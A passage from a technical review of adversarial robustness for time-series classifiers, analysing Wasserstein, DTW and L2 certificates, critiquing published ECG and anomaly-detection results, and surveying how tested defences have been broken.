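A radius for shifted signals means little unless the defender also reports the constant $c$. For a standardised signal with 96 steps and $c = 3$, the total after shifting is 288, so a radius of 0.01 allows the attacker to move 2.88 units of amplitude by one step, where one unit is the signal's standard deviation. With $c = 5$, the same radius allows 4.8 units.

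The direct radius depends on the sampling rate, though not on a constant. Recording the same signal twice as often doubles the size and number of the cumulative sums, so the distance for the same physical change is about four times as large.

If the defender chooses $c$ separately for each signal, for example from its lowest value, an attacker who lowers that value also changes how the conversion treats all the others. The certificate remains valid for distances between converted signals, but the defender can no longer translate its radius into a fixed amount of movement in the original signal.

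Certifying the cumulative sums directly also has a sound mathematical basis. *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images* (Lager, Mordant and Moscovich, 2025) describes a distance for inputs with negative values. It adds the negative part of each input to the positive part of the other and measures the transport between the two sums. At order 1, this is a true distance, but at higher orders it can break the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. *Virtual persistence diagrams, signed measures, Wasserstein distances, and Banach spaces* (2020) explains that the extension works at order 1 because adding the same mass to both inputs leaves the distance unchanged. For a signal over time, this order-1 distance is again the sum of absolute differences between cumulative sums.

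### Moving a wave or deleting it

Neither option preserves the intuition that moving something further should increase the distance. Engquist and Yang warn that the optimal transport plan may match a signal's positive part to its own negative part instead of to the other signal. In a small example of this problem, the original signal is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), a wave with one peak and one trough.

| Change | Attacked signal | Differences between cumulative sums | Distance |
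|---|---|---|---|
| shift by one step | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| shift by four steps | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1) | 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 2 |
| delete the wave | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Both shifts have the same distance, and deleting the wave takes half that distance, because the attacker only has to move the peak into the trough beside it. Any radius that covers the shortest shift of this wave therefore covers its deletion, after which no classifier could recognise it. Adding a constant does not help, because the constant cancels.

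A defender could instead treat the positive and negative parts of the signal as two separate channels, each with its own total. The shifts would then have transport costs of 2 and 8, and the attacker could not delete the wave. However, raising one peak would require lowering the signal somewhere else above the baseline, which may not be a realistic restriction. *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion* (2020) lists this separation among several conversions and notes that some work better in practice than others. *A Transportation $L^p$ Distance for Signal Analysis* (Thorpe, Park and colleagues, 2016) proposes a distance that combines movement with differences in value and handles signed signals with several channels. No published certificate seems to use either approach.

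Harmless measurement noise can also use up much of the radius. In a cumulative sum, independent errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk. If each of $n$ values has an error with standard deviation $s$, and the total stays fixed, the expected distance is about $0.31\,s\,n^{3/2}$. For 96 steps and errors of 1% of the signal's standard deviation, which a cardiologist would not notice, that is about 2.9, or 0.010 after conversion with $c = 3$. A certified radius of 0.01 in those units would barely cover this noise.

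### Changes in the total and several channels

So far, the attacker has had to keep the signal's total constant. This condition holds automatically if the deployed system standardises every input before classifying it, because the total is then always zero. However, the certificate then applies to changes in the standardised signal, and changing one raw value alters the mean and standard deviation, and therefore every standardised value. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which studies sensor signals, warns that adversarial examples found in normalised space may violate the physical limits the threat model was meant to impose.

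Without standardisation, the two options treat a change in the total differently. Shifting and rescaling hides some changes. With $c = 3$, an attacker can increase the amplitude by 10% and raise the baseline by 0.3 at a distance of zero, because the converted signal stays the same. This is the time-series version of dimming an image. The change is harmless if the classifier works on the converted signal, but the certificate does not protect a classifier that works on the raw signal.

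With cumulative sums, a change in the total appears in the last sum. The defender can add noise to that sum too and certify a radius in the L1 norm over all $n$ sums. The size of a change in this norm then depends on when it happens, so reversing the series would change the radius. For example, adding 0.01 to the first of 96 values changes every sum, for an L1 distance of 0.96, while adding it to the last value gives a distance of 0.01.

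A more sensible threat model would penalise moving mass at one rate and adding or removing it at another. *A Wasserstein norm for signed measures* (2019) develops a distance of this kind, and *Fast Optimal Transport Averaging of Neuroimaging Data* (2015) uses a related one to compare brain images with different totals. Flow smoothing could probably accommodate such a distance by adding a flow between each time step and an outside reservoir. The flows would no longer be unique, but the proof for images already allows for non-unique flows.

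Levine and Feizi's result for colour images carries over to signals with several channels if mass stays within its channel and every channel keeps its total. The distance is then the sum of the distances within each channel, so an attacker may use the whole radius on one channel. A 12-lead ECG with 96 steps per lead has 12 × 95 = 1,140 flows, and the L1 equivalence remains exact because each lead is one-dimensional.

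The channels also need a common scale, because a distance in millivolts can't be added to one in degrees. The defender therefore has to give each channel a weight and add less noise to channels with larger weights. If mass could also move between channels, for instance between neighbouring electrodes, it could again reach the same destination by several routes, and the defender would need the two-dimensional theorem.

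### A Wasserstein attack on ECGs

The only published Wasserstein-bounded attack on time series appears to be Wasserstein PGD, which Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) describe in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*. Each round takes the usual gradient step, then applies a two-step projection.

1. The attacker clips every value to within a fixed L-infinity distance of the original.
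2. If the signal is still outside the Wasserstein ball, the attacker uses gradient descent to reduce the distance until the signal is inside, or gives up after a set number of attempts.

Gradient descent alone was slow and often ended at a poor solution. Clipping first gave it a better starting point, and the attack generally succeeded more often with this step.

They tested the attack on ECG datasets from the UCR archive, using a multilayer perceptron, a fully convolutional network, a smaller convolutional network and a residual network. The table gives the range of accuracies across the four networks and the highest success rate (the share of signals whose label the attack changed).

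| Dataset | Classes | Training signals | Test signals | Steps | Accuracy before attack (%) | Highest success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 5 | 500 | 4,500 | 140 | 92.8 to 93.9 | 100 |
| ECG200 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 83.0 to 91.6 | 62 |
| ECGFiveDays | 2 | 23 | 861 | 136 | 88.5 to 99.3 | 74 |

Wang and colleagues give the length of ECG5000 signals as 160, but *Closed-Form Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Alignment* (2022) lists 140 for the archive's version. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher success rate on ECG5000 to the dataset having more classes, with more overlap between them.

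On ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, the success rate first rises with the bound and then falls. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the search becoming ineffective when the space is too large. But, as with images, a sound attack never does worse with a larger bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a falling success rate as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. The figures of 62% and 74% are therefore the least a better attack would achieve at the same or larger bounds, and the classifiers may be much more vulnerable.

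The projection is a likely cause. The gradient of the distance with respect to one value is the sum of the signs of all the differences from that step onwards, so in a signal with 96 steps, a round of descent can change the first value by 96 times as much as the last. The result is inside the ball but may be far from the nearest allowed signal, and the procedure does not force the total to stay constant.

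An attacker could avoid this by working on the flows directly, as Wegel and colleagues do for images. In one dimension, the allowed set of flows is an L1 ball, and projecting onto it requires only a sort and a subtraction. This attack would be simple to implement and would test these classifiers better.

The ordinary L-infinity PGD attack that Wang and colleagues used for comparison also missed adversarial examples. To match the strength of the attacks, they set its radius to the largest L-infinity change among their Wasserstein examples. Wasserstein PGD usually succeeded more often, which they present as an advantage. However, all the Wasserstein examples lie inside that L-infinity ball, so a thorough L-infinity attack would have succeeded at least as often.

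The scale of the published radii is also unclear. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a single value cannot change by more than the Wasserstein distance, because its change is the difference between two neighbouring flows. Yet they mention examples at a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 with an L-infinity change of 0.2. They may have averaged over the time steps instead of adding them up, or rescaled the signals before measuring the distance. They don't describe either step, and they don't mention converting negative values.

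### Testing Wasserstein smoothing on ECGs

Wang and colleagues also tried Wasserstein smoothing as a defence. They first measured certified accuracy with $\sigma = 0.01$, averaging the base classifier's class probabilities over 100 noisy copies of each signal. Certified accuracy was 100% at radii below 0.01, fell as the radius increased, and stopped falling at radii above 0.1.

A hundred copies are too few to support certificates that large. The certificate needs a lower confidence bound on the average probability, and the paper does not describe one. The next table gives the largest radius that each number of unanimous votes can certify at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 95% confidence. These radii are calculated from the formulas and are not published results.

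| Unanimous votes | Radius, ratio condition | Radius, tighter formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| 8.3 million | 0.052 | 0.100 |
| 5.8 trillion | 0.100 | 0.195 |

Wang and colleagues use the ratio condition, so their experiment cannot certify robustness beyond about 0.012. For averaged probabilities, the usual confidence bound, Hoeffding's inequality, would reduce this limit to 0.007. Beyond 0.020, the lower bound on robust accuracy from the 100 copies is zero, whichever formula the defender uses.

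Rounding could explain the flat part of the curve. If a computer rounds the average probability to exactly 1, the condition holds at every radius. At $\sigma = 0.01$, this would flatten the curve from a radius of 0.059 in single-precision arithmetic and 0.130 in double precision. The reported 0.1 lies between the two. With a confidence bound, the curve would have to reach zero at some radius.

The 100% figure at small radii is also doubtful, because none of the twelve undefended networks in the table above was more than 99.3% accurate. Either smoothing removed every remaining error or the figure leaves out signals the network had already misclassified.

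It is also unclear how much noise the classifiers had to tolerate. Flow noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ has a standard deviation of about 0.014 at each value. On a standardised signal, that is barely visible, and a radius of 0.012 lets an attacker move only 0.012 standard deviations by one step. If the signal were instead converted with $c = 3$ and 96 steps, the same noise would be about four times as large as the signal's own variation. The high certified accuracy suggests that the signals were standardised, in which case the certificates cover only tiny changes.

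A second experiment measured how many attacked signals could be classified correctly with smoothing. Wang and colleagues used only signals on which the attack had succeeded, so accuracy without smoothing was zero, and raised $\sigma$ to 0.1. On ECG200 and ECG5000, smoothing restored some correct labels at small Wasserstein distances, but the gain shrank as the distance grew and levelled off at a low value beyond 0.06. When the attack's L-infinity bound was 0.2 instead of 0.1, the gain was very small at every distance.

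These results use ten times as much noise as the certified ones, so they describe a different smoothed classifier and do not give an upper bound on the certified accuracy. They are also hard to interpret. They exclude every signal on which the attack failed, which makes the defence look worse, but the attack apparently targeted the undefended network rather than the smoothed one, which makes the defence look better. Wang and colleagues also do not mention training the base classifiers on noisy signals, as Levine and Feizi did for images. Without that training, a base classifier often fails on noisy copies, so the weak results may reflect this implementation more than smoothing itself.

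Wang and colleagues suggest that a flow representation designed for time series could give stronger certificates. This seems unlikely for the distance they use, because a signal with $n$ values and a fixed total needs $n-1$ numbers to describe it, and the one-dimensional flow already uses that many and reproduces the distance exactly. Training on noisy signals, using more votes, applying the tighter formula or changing the kind of noise is more promising, and ECG networks are small enough to make 100,000 votes per signal practical.

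No later attack or certificate for Wasserstein-bounded changes to time series appears to have been published by October 2026. Recent work on ECGs has moved towards other definitions of a small change. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) argues that changing raw ECG values often produces waveforms that no heart would generate, so it changes a network's internal representation instead. *SCAR* (2025) looks for a single physiologically plausible change that fools a classifier on many ECGs. Among newer papers on time series certification, *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) uses a self-ensemble method, and *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) provides certificates for time warping.

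## Certifying time series under other distances

Most certificates for time series use the L2 norm, which compares two signals step by step. This suits random sensor noise, but it makes even a short delay look like a large change. Besides the Wasserstein distance, researchers have tried replacing the L2 norm with statistical summaries of a signal and with dynamic time warping (DTW), which aligns two signals before comparing them. Each alternative has a published certificate, but both guarantees are stronger than their proofs support.

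### L2 smoothing

The Gaussian certificate of Cohen and colleagues applies directly to a signal because a signal, like an image, is a list of numbers. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* found that the certificate performed only modestly on time series. Averaging several separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) makes the vote clearer, but five networks take five times as long to train as one, so the self-ensemble method trains only one.

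1. Training. Each noisy training signal gets a random mask that sets about 10% of its values to zero.
2. Choosing masks. The defender draws five masks once and keeps them for every input.
3. Voting. The network classifies each noisy copy under all five masks. The defender averages the five outputs, and the leading class gets one vote.

The certificate still holds because the network and its fixed masks together count as one base classifier. Training takes about a fifth as long as it does for a deep ensemble, but each vote still requires five runs of the network.

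The table shows average certified L2 radii for InceptionTime, a convolutional network, with noise of standard deviation 0.4 and 1,000 votes per signal. Accuracies are in brackets.

| Dataset | Steps | One network | Deep ensemble | Self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 166 | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) |
| SyntheticControl | 60 | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) |
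| CBF | 128 | 0.979 (100%) | 0.981 (100%) | 0.978 (99.9%) |
| CricketX | 300 | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) |
| CricketY | 300 | 0.776 (83.6%) | 0.806 (82.8%) | 0.795 (80.5%) |
| CricketZ | 300 | 0.825 (83.1%) | 0.836 (84.6%) | 0.840 (83.8%) |

The self-ensemble more than doubles the radius on ChlorineConcentration, makes little difference on four datasets and does worse on SyntheticControl. The paper also advises against using it for recurrent networks, which process a signal one step at a time and perform poorly when values are missing.

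A standardised signal of 300 steps has an L2 norm of about 17.3, so a radius of 0.86 is 5% of that norm. If the signal is a sine wave with a period of 50 steps, delaying it by one step changes it by an L2 distance of 2.2, well outside that radius.

The average radii do not count misclassified signals as zero. If they did, one CricketX result at a noise level of 0.1 would imply an average radius of 0.33 for the correctly classified signals, but 1,000 votes at the stated error rate of 0.1% can certify at most 0.246. A few reported averages reach 0.248, slightly above that limit, and the formula given in the paper sets a lower limit of about 0.20. The comparison between methods may well hold, but the radii are probably somewhat too large.

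### Deterministic verification

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses star sets for deterministic verification of networks that process time series. A star set contains every signal formed by adding a weighted sum of fixed patterns to a central signal, with linear limits on the weights. For example, it can describe every signal in which one sensor reading is off by up to 2 in either direction. The verifier passes the set through the network layer by layer, either exactly or using a slightly larger set that is easier to compute. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies the method to recurrent networks.

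Star sets could also describe a Wasserstein ball around a signal, because a limit on the L1 norm of its flows can be written as linear constraints. No one appears to have published this combination.

Preprocessing is a practical obstacle to certification. At CERN, a network helps operators align crystals that steer stray particles away from the beam of the Large Hadron Collider. The system standardises each window of sensor readings before the network classifies it. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* explains that a verifier would need special approximations for this step, and tests the system with attacks instead. The attacks add a shared disturbance to both sensors' signals, because both sensors respond to the same beam, and separate noise to each. Fine-tuning on attacked signals raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6% without reducing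 clean accuracy.

The CERN network classifies overlapping windows, and the attack produced errors that persisted across neighbouring windows. A certificate for one window would not limit how long such errors could last.

### Statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, argue that norms measure similarity between signals poorly. In the ChlorineConcentration dataset, they found pairs of signals from different classes within an L2 distance of 0.3. If both signals in such a pair have certified radii above 0.3, the classifier must give them the same label, so it misclassifies at least one.

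This casts doubt on the largest L2 radii for that dataset. At a noise level of 1.6, all the networks in the self-ensemble experiments had average radii between 2.9 and 3.8, but their accuracies were between 53% and 56%. They were probably giving almost every signal the same label.

In their TSA-STAT framework, Belkhouja and Doppa instead limit how far an attacker may change a few summary statistics of each channel. They use the mean, standard deviation and root mean square, together with either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme they are). The attacker transforms the signal with a polynomial whose coefficients minimise two losses, one for missing the target class and one for changing the statistics.

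None of these statistics depends on the order of the values, so an attacker could reverse a signal or shuffle its time steps at a distance of zero. The attack starts from a real signal and tends to produce plausible results, but a certificate would have to cover the shuffled signals too.

The TSA-STAT certificate covers only perturbations that raise or lower a whole channel by a constant. It compares the vote under Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to the vote under noise with a mean of $\mu$, and bounds how large $\mu$ can be before the winning class might change. Shifting the mean of the noise is the same as adding a constant offset to the signal. Belkhouja and Doppa extend the claim to every signal whose mean is close to the original's. That cannot be right, because standardised signals all have a mean of zero and would all have to get the same label.

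The bound also looks wrong. For one channel, the published formula shrinks the certified offset as the noise grows, whereas the same argument in the self-ensemble paper makes the radius proportional to the noise. The formula seems to use the covariance matrix of the noise where it should use the inverse. Even a corrected version would do little for a system that standardises its inputs, since that already removes any constant offset.

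### Dynamic time warping

DTW lets one step of a signal match several neighbouring steps of another. It pairs the first steps with each other and the last steps with each other, never moves backwards and leaves no step unpaired. The distance is the L2 size of the differences under the best pairing $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(x,x') = \min_\pi \Big(\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} (x_i - x'_j)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Take the pulse (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the same pulse one step later, (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0).

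| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Its value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step of the delayed pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Its value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair matches, so the DTW distance is zero, but the L2 distance is 3.16. In practice, a band usually limits the pairing to steps at most $w$ apart.

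### From an L2 radius to a DTW radius

*Fortifying Time Series* (NeurIPS 2025) gives what it describes as the first certificate for DTW. The certificate covers anomaly detectors, which score each window of a signal and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The first step is an L2 certificate. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the window and takes the median of their scores, which is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean. If 90% of the noisy scores are above the threshold and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the median stays above the threshold for any change to the window with an L2 norm up to 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, before allowing for sampling error.

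The second step uses the Keogh lower bound, a quick way to compute a minimum DTW distance between two signals. For each step of the original signal, the defender finds the highest and lowest values within $w$ steps, which form an envelope around the signal. DTW must pair each step of the altered signal with an original value within $w$ steps, so any amount by which the altered signal falls outside the envelope adds to the distance. The L2 norm of these amounts is therefore a lower bound on the DTW distance.

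An altered signal can also move within the envelope at no cost. Let $\Delta_i$ be the furthest it can move at step $i$ without leaving the envelope, and let $R$ be the L2 size of all these movements together. Splitting any change into the part inside the envelope and the part outside gives

$$\|x'-x\|_2 \le R + \mathrm{DTW}_w(x,x')$$

If the L2 certificate has radius $r$, every signal within DTW distance $r - R$ is inside the L2 ball. This gives a DTW certificate whenever $r > R$.

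### An error in the published radius

The published theorem gives a larger radius, where $M$ is the largest of the $\Delta_i$:

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

Its proof assumes that the smallest perturbation that leaves the L2 ball goes outside the envelope at only one step. A perturbation that goes slightly outside the envelope at several steps can be smaller, as the example of a short ramp shows.

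In the signal (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4) with a band of one step, the five middle values can each move by 1 within the envelope, so $R$ is √5 and $M$ is 1. If the L2 radius is 2.9, the published formula certifies a DTW radius of 1.1.

An attacker changes the signal to (0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4, 4). DTW can pair each of the four raised values with the next step of the original, a difference of 0.5 each, and match everything else exactly. The DTW distance is therefore at most 1.0, inside the supposedly certified radius, but the L2 distance is 3.0, outside the radius of 2.9. A detector with a linear score can meet all the theorem's conditions and still change its decision on this signal.

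The corrected radius is 2.9 − √5, or 0.66. For the 50-step windows in the paper's main experiments, the published formula can overstate the radius by a factor of up to about seven. The same windows receive certificates under both formulas, because each formula is positive only when $r$ exceeds $R$.

With the correction, the certificate covers the whole DTW ball as long as pairings stay within the band, which is four steps by default. Without the band, a longer delay could also have a distance of zero, and the certificate would not cover it.

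The certificate covers only signals already inside the L2 ball, so it adds no protection beyond that ball. Certifying the seven-step pulse above with a band of only one step would require an L2 radius greater than 3.74, which is more than the height of the pulse. The method therefore works best on signals that change little from one step to the next.

### Results for anomaly detectors

The experiments cover three detectors (COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS) and eight datasets, including Mars rover telemetry, server monitoring and credit-card transactions. At a noise level of 0.5, between 10.6% and 99.9% of windows received a certificate, and average published radii ranged from 0.011 to 0.351. On the server data, widening the band from two steps to ten reduced the certified share from 82.8% to 71.1%, and longer windows reduced it further.

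COUTA had the highest share, on the credit-card data, but its F1 score there was 0.003, so it was almost useless as a detector even though it was provably stable. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies the detector finds.

Some of the largest radii cannot be right under the stated settings. With 1,000 noisy copies and an error rate of 0.1%, the L2 radius is at most 2.46 times the noise level, or 1.23. The DTW radius cannot exceed the L2 radius, yet three of the reported maxima are above 2.2, which would have needed millions of copies.

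The most prominent result is a gain of up to 18.7 percentage points in F1 under a DTW-based attack. The table gives COUTA's scores.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | L2-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
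| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The gain on UCR-1, from 0.761 to 0.948, is an empirical result, because the attack's DTW budget of 1.0 exceeded COUTA's average certified radius of 0.177. The DTW formula cannot have caused the gain, because it only calculates a radius after the detector has made its decision. More likely causes are the median score and the denoising of the noisy copies. The defended detector scored 0.949 on UCR-1 without an attack, so the attack barely affected it.

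### Certified forecasts

In forecasting, the Wasserstein distance can measure the change in the output. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies models that output a probability distribution for each future value, such as tomorrow's sales. The attacker changes past values by a small L2 amount, and the certificate bounds how far the forecast distribution can move. At order 1, the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions is the average difference between their quantiles.

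The smoothed forecaster adds Gaussian noise to the past values and combines the resulting forecasts. If $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the combined forecast and $\sigma$ the noise level, then for very small changes the forecast moves by at most

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr$$

per unit of L2 change, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For a bell-shaped forecast with standard deviation $s$, this simplifies to $s/\sigma$. If tomorrow's sales have a standard deviation of 10 units and the noise level is 2, the forecast's quantiles move by at most 5 units on average for each unit of change in the past values. A less certain forecast therefore gets a weaker guarantee.

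For larger changes, Yoon and colleagues prove only that some constant limits the movement. Their guarantee also treats each future day separately, so an attacker might still change how the days depend on one another.

The experiments tested DeepAR, a standard forecasting network, on exchange-rate, traffic, electricity and M4-Daily data. Smoothing mostly reduced forecast errors under moderate and large attacks, but sometimes increased them slightly under weak ones. Training on noisy data reduced errors at every attack size. The experiments did not measure how tight the bound is. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extends smoothing to forecasters that predict several series at once.

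### Delays and changes of amplitude

The table shows five changes to the pulse (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0). DTW has no warping band here, and the Wasserstein distance is computed after dividing each signal by its total. The columns have different units, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Change | Altered signal | L2 | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delay by one step | (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0) | 3.16 | 0 | 1 |
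| delay by two steps | (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0) | 4.47 | 0 | 2 |
| hold the peak for an extra step | (0, 1, 3, 3, 1, 0, 0) | 2.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| raise the amplitude by 20% | (0, 1.2, 3.6, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| move a tenth of the mass from the peak to the next step | (0, 1, 2.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.1 |

DTW is unaffected by the delays and the longer peak but increases when the amplitude changes. The normalised Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the delay and does not change with amplitude. DTW therefore suits a late trigger or a drifting clock, while the normalised Wasserstein distance suits a sensor with the wrong gain or a pulse that spreads slightly. L2 suits independent noise at each step.

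The right distance also depends on what distinguishes the classes. In a heart recording, a longer interval or a wider wave may be the sign of disease that the classifier should detect. If the distance ignores such changes, certification would require the classifier to mislabel some recordings. The normalised Wasserstein distance has the same problem when amplitude separates the classes.

A defender who only expects the whole signal to arrive early or late can check every possible shift without a new distance. With shifts of up to four steps in either direction and a fixed rule for filling the gaps at the ends, there are only nine possible signals. Classifying all nine proves whether the label changes. If the smoothed classifier gives all nine the same label, each with an L2 certificate, that label is certified for any of these shifts followed by an L2 perturbation within the smallest of the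 nine radii. The chances of error in the nine certificates add up, so each needs a stricter confidence level.

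## Whether a certificate is a stronger defence than a tested one

Wang and colleagues, who tried Wasserstein smoothing on heart signals, call certified robustness "the most powerful defense method to date as it is provable" in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*. In their tests, smoothing restored few of the labels that the attack had changed, so "powerful" here refers to the proof and implies little about accuracy. Most people who rank certificates first do so for the same reason, that a correct proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* calls adversarial training the most practical empirical method, but criticises it for being slow and offering no guarantee.

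### The record of broken defences

The best evidence for this view is how often tested defences have failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defence's design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last.

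They had a different remedy for each cause.

| Why the gradient fails | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| One step of the defence has no useful derivative | runs the real step forwards, but uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
| The defence changes the input at random | averages the gradient over many random draws |
| The defence runs a long chain of computations, so the gradient vanishes or explodes | searches over a different variable, for which the gradient stays usable |

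The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR papers with provable claims, including one by Sinha and colleagues, so their count does not compare certified defences with uncertified ones.

Testing improved after that. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, in 2017, but about a third did by 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, without new techniques, and most of these defences were no more accurate under attack than an ordinary network. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

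All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues picked failed, but this can't be used to estimate how many defences would fail overall, because they chose papers that each illustrated a different idea. They reported on every defence they picked, so the count doesn't leave out any that withstood attack.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also tried to run the code from 211 defence papers and succeeded with only 46. Most of the failures were due to outdated software and missing instructions. Many published defences have probably never faced an independent attack.

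### Defences tested since 2024

Newer defences still lose accuracy when outsiders test them. "Ensemble everything everywhere" had done well against AutoAttack, and the changes needed to fool it looked meaningful to people, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence was less robust than its designers had claimed, because gradient masking had inflated the results.

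Much recent testing concerns purification, in which a generative model cleans the input before an ordinary classifier labels it. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the image and removes it again over many steps, ideally removing the attacker's change as well. Computing an exact gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so earlier testers used approximations. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) obtained the exact gradient by storing the intermediate images and recomputing one step at a time while working backwards. The table shows percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, with attacks at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

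| Purifier | Clean | Earlier figures under attack | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, continuous | 93.33 | 70.64 and 46.88 | 42.75 |
| Diffusion, discrete | 92.94 | 54.69 | 35.29 |
| Energy-based | 85.69 | none listed | 6.08 |

The continuous purifier's designers had reported 70.64%. An intermediate attack, DiffAttack, had already lowered this to 46.88% according to its developers, but Du and colleagues got 61.57% when they reran it with their own scoring. The percentages are consistent with a test on 510 images, which would give a margin of error of about four points either way, so the exact gradients may have improved little on the best earlier figure for this purifier.

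An older attack fails on these purifiers because it relies on the approximation that the cleaning step leaves the image unchanged, so its failure is not evidence of robustness. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works for simple filters and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images too much.

Certified classifiers also use diffusion models, as denoisers for randomized smoothing. An attack with a better gradient can overturn a tested claim about a diffusion-based defence, but not this guarantee, because the proof relies on the vote over noisy copies of the input and holds for any base classifier, even one with misleading gradients.

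Testing may come to need less human effort. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can break published defences without help. In the paper's first version, the best agent broke 21% of the real-world defences, and in the published version an ensemble of agents broke 37%. These percentages reflect the skill of agents built on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the other 63% of defences are not necessarily sound. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack does not prove that a defence is broken, because some implementations may be simplified or badly tuned. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. If agents learn to carry them out reliably, surviving a test will become better evidence of robustness than it has been.

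### What adversarial training has kept

Adversarial training is the main exception to the record of failure. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it kept 47% accuracy, in line with the 46% to 50% that its designers had reported under PGD. Many defended models that researchers had considered reliable later lost significant accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not transfer between threat models.

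The result depends on the attack used in training. The other adversarially trained defence in the 2018 study used faster one-step attacks for part of its training and scored 15%, even though the attack radius was half as large. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that combined adversarial training with a new idea did worse than adversarial training alone, because their training attacks could not reliably find adversarial examples.

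For Wasserstein bounds, the record of tested defences is shorter and worse. When Wu and colleagues attacked Wong and colleagues' MNIST classifier with dual projection, its accuracy fell from 95% to 1.1%, a collapse as complete as any in the 2018 study. Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier lost accuracy but did not collapse. The classifiers trained by Wu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues did better, but the published tests of each seem to use only its own designers' attacks.

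A tester can look for signs that gradient masking explains a good result. Athalye and colleagues list five:

1. A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
2. An attack without gradients does better than one that uses them.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
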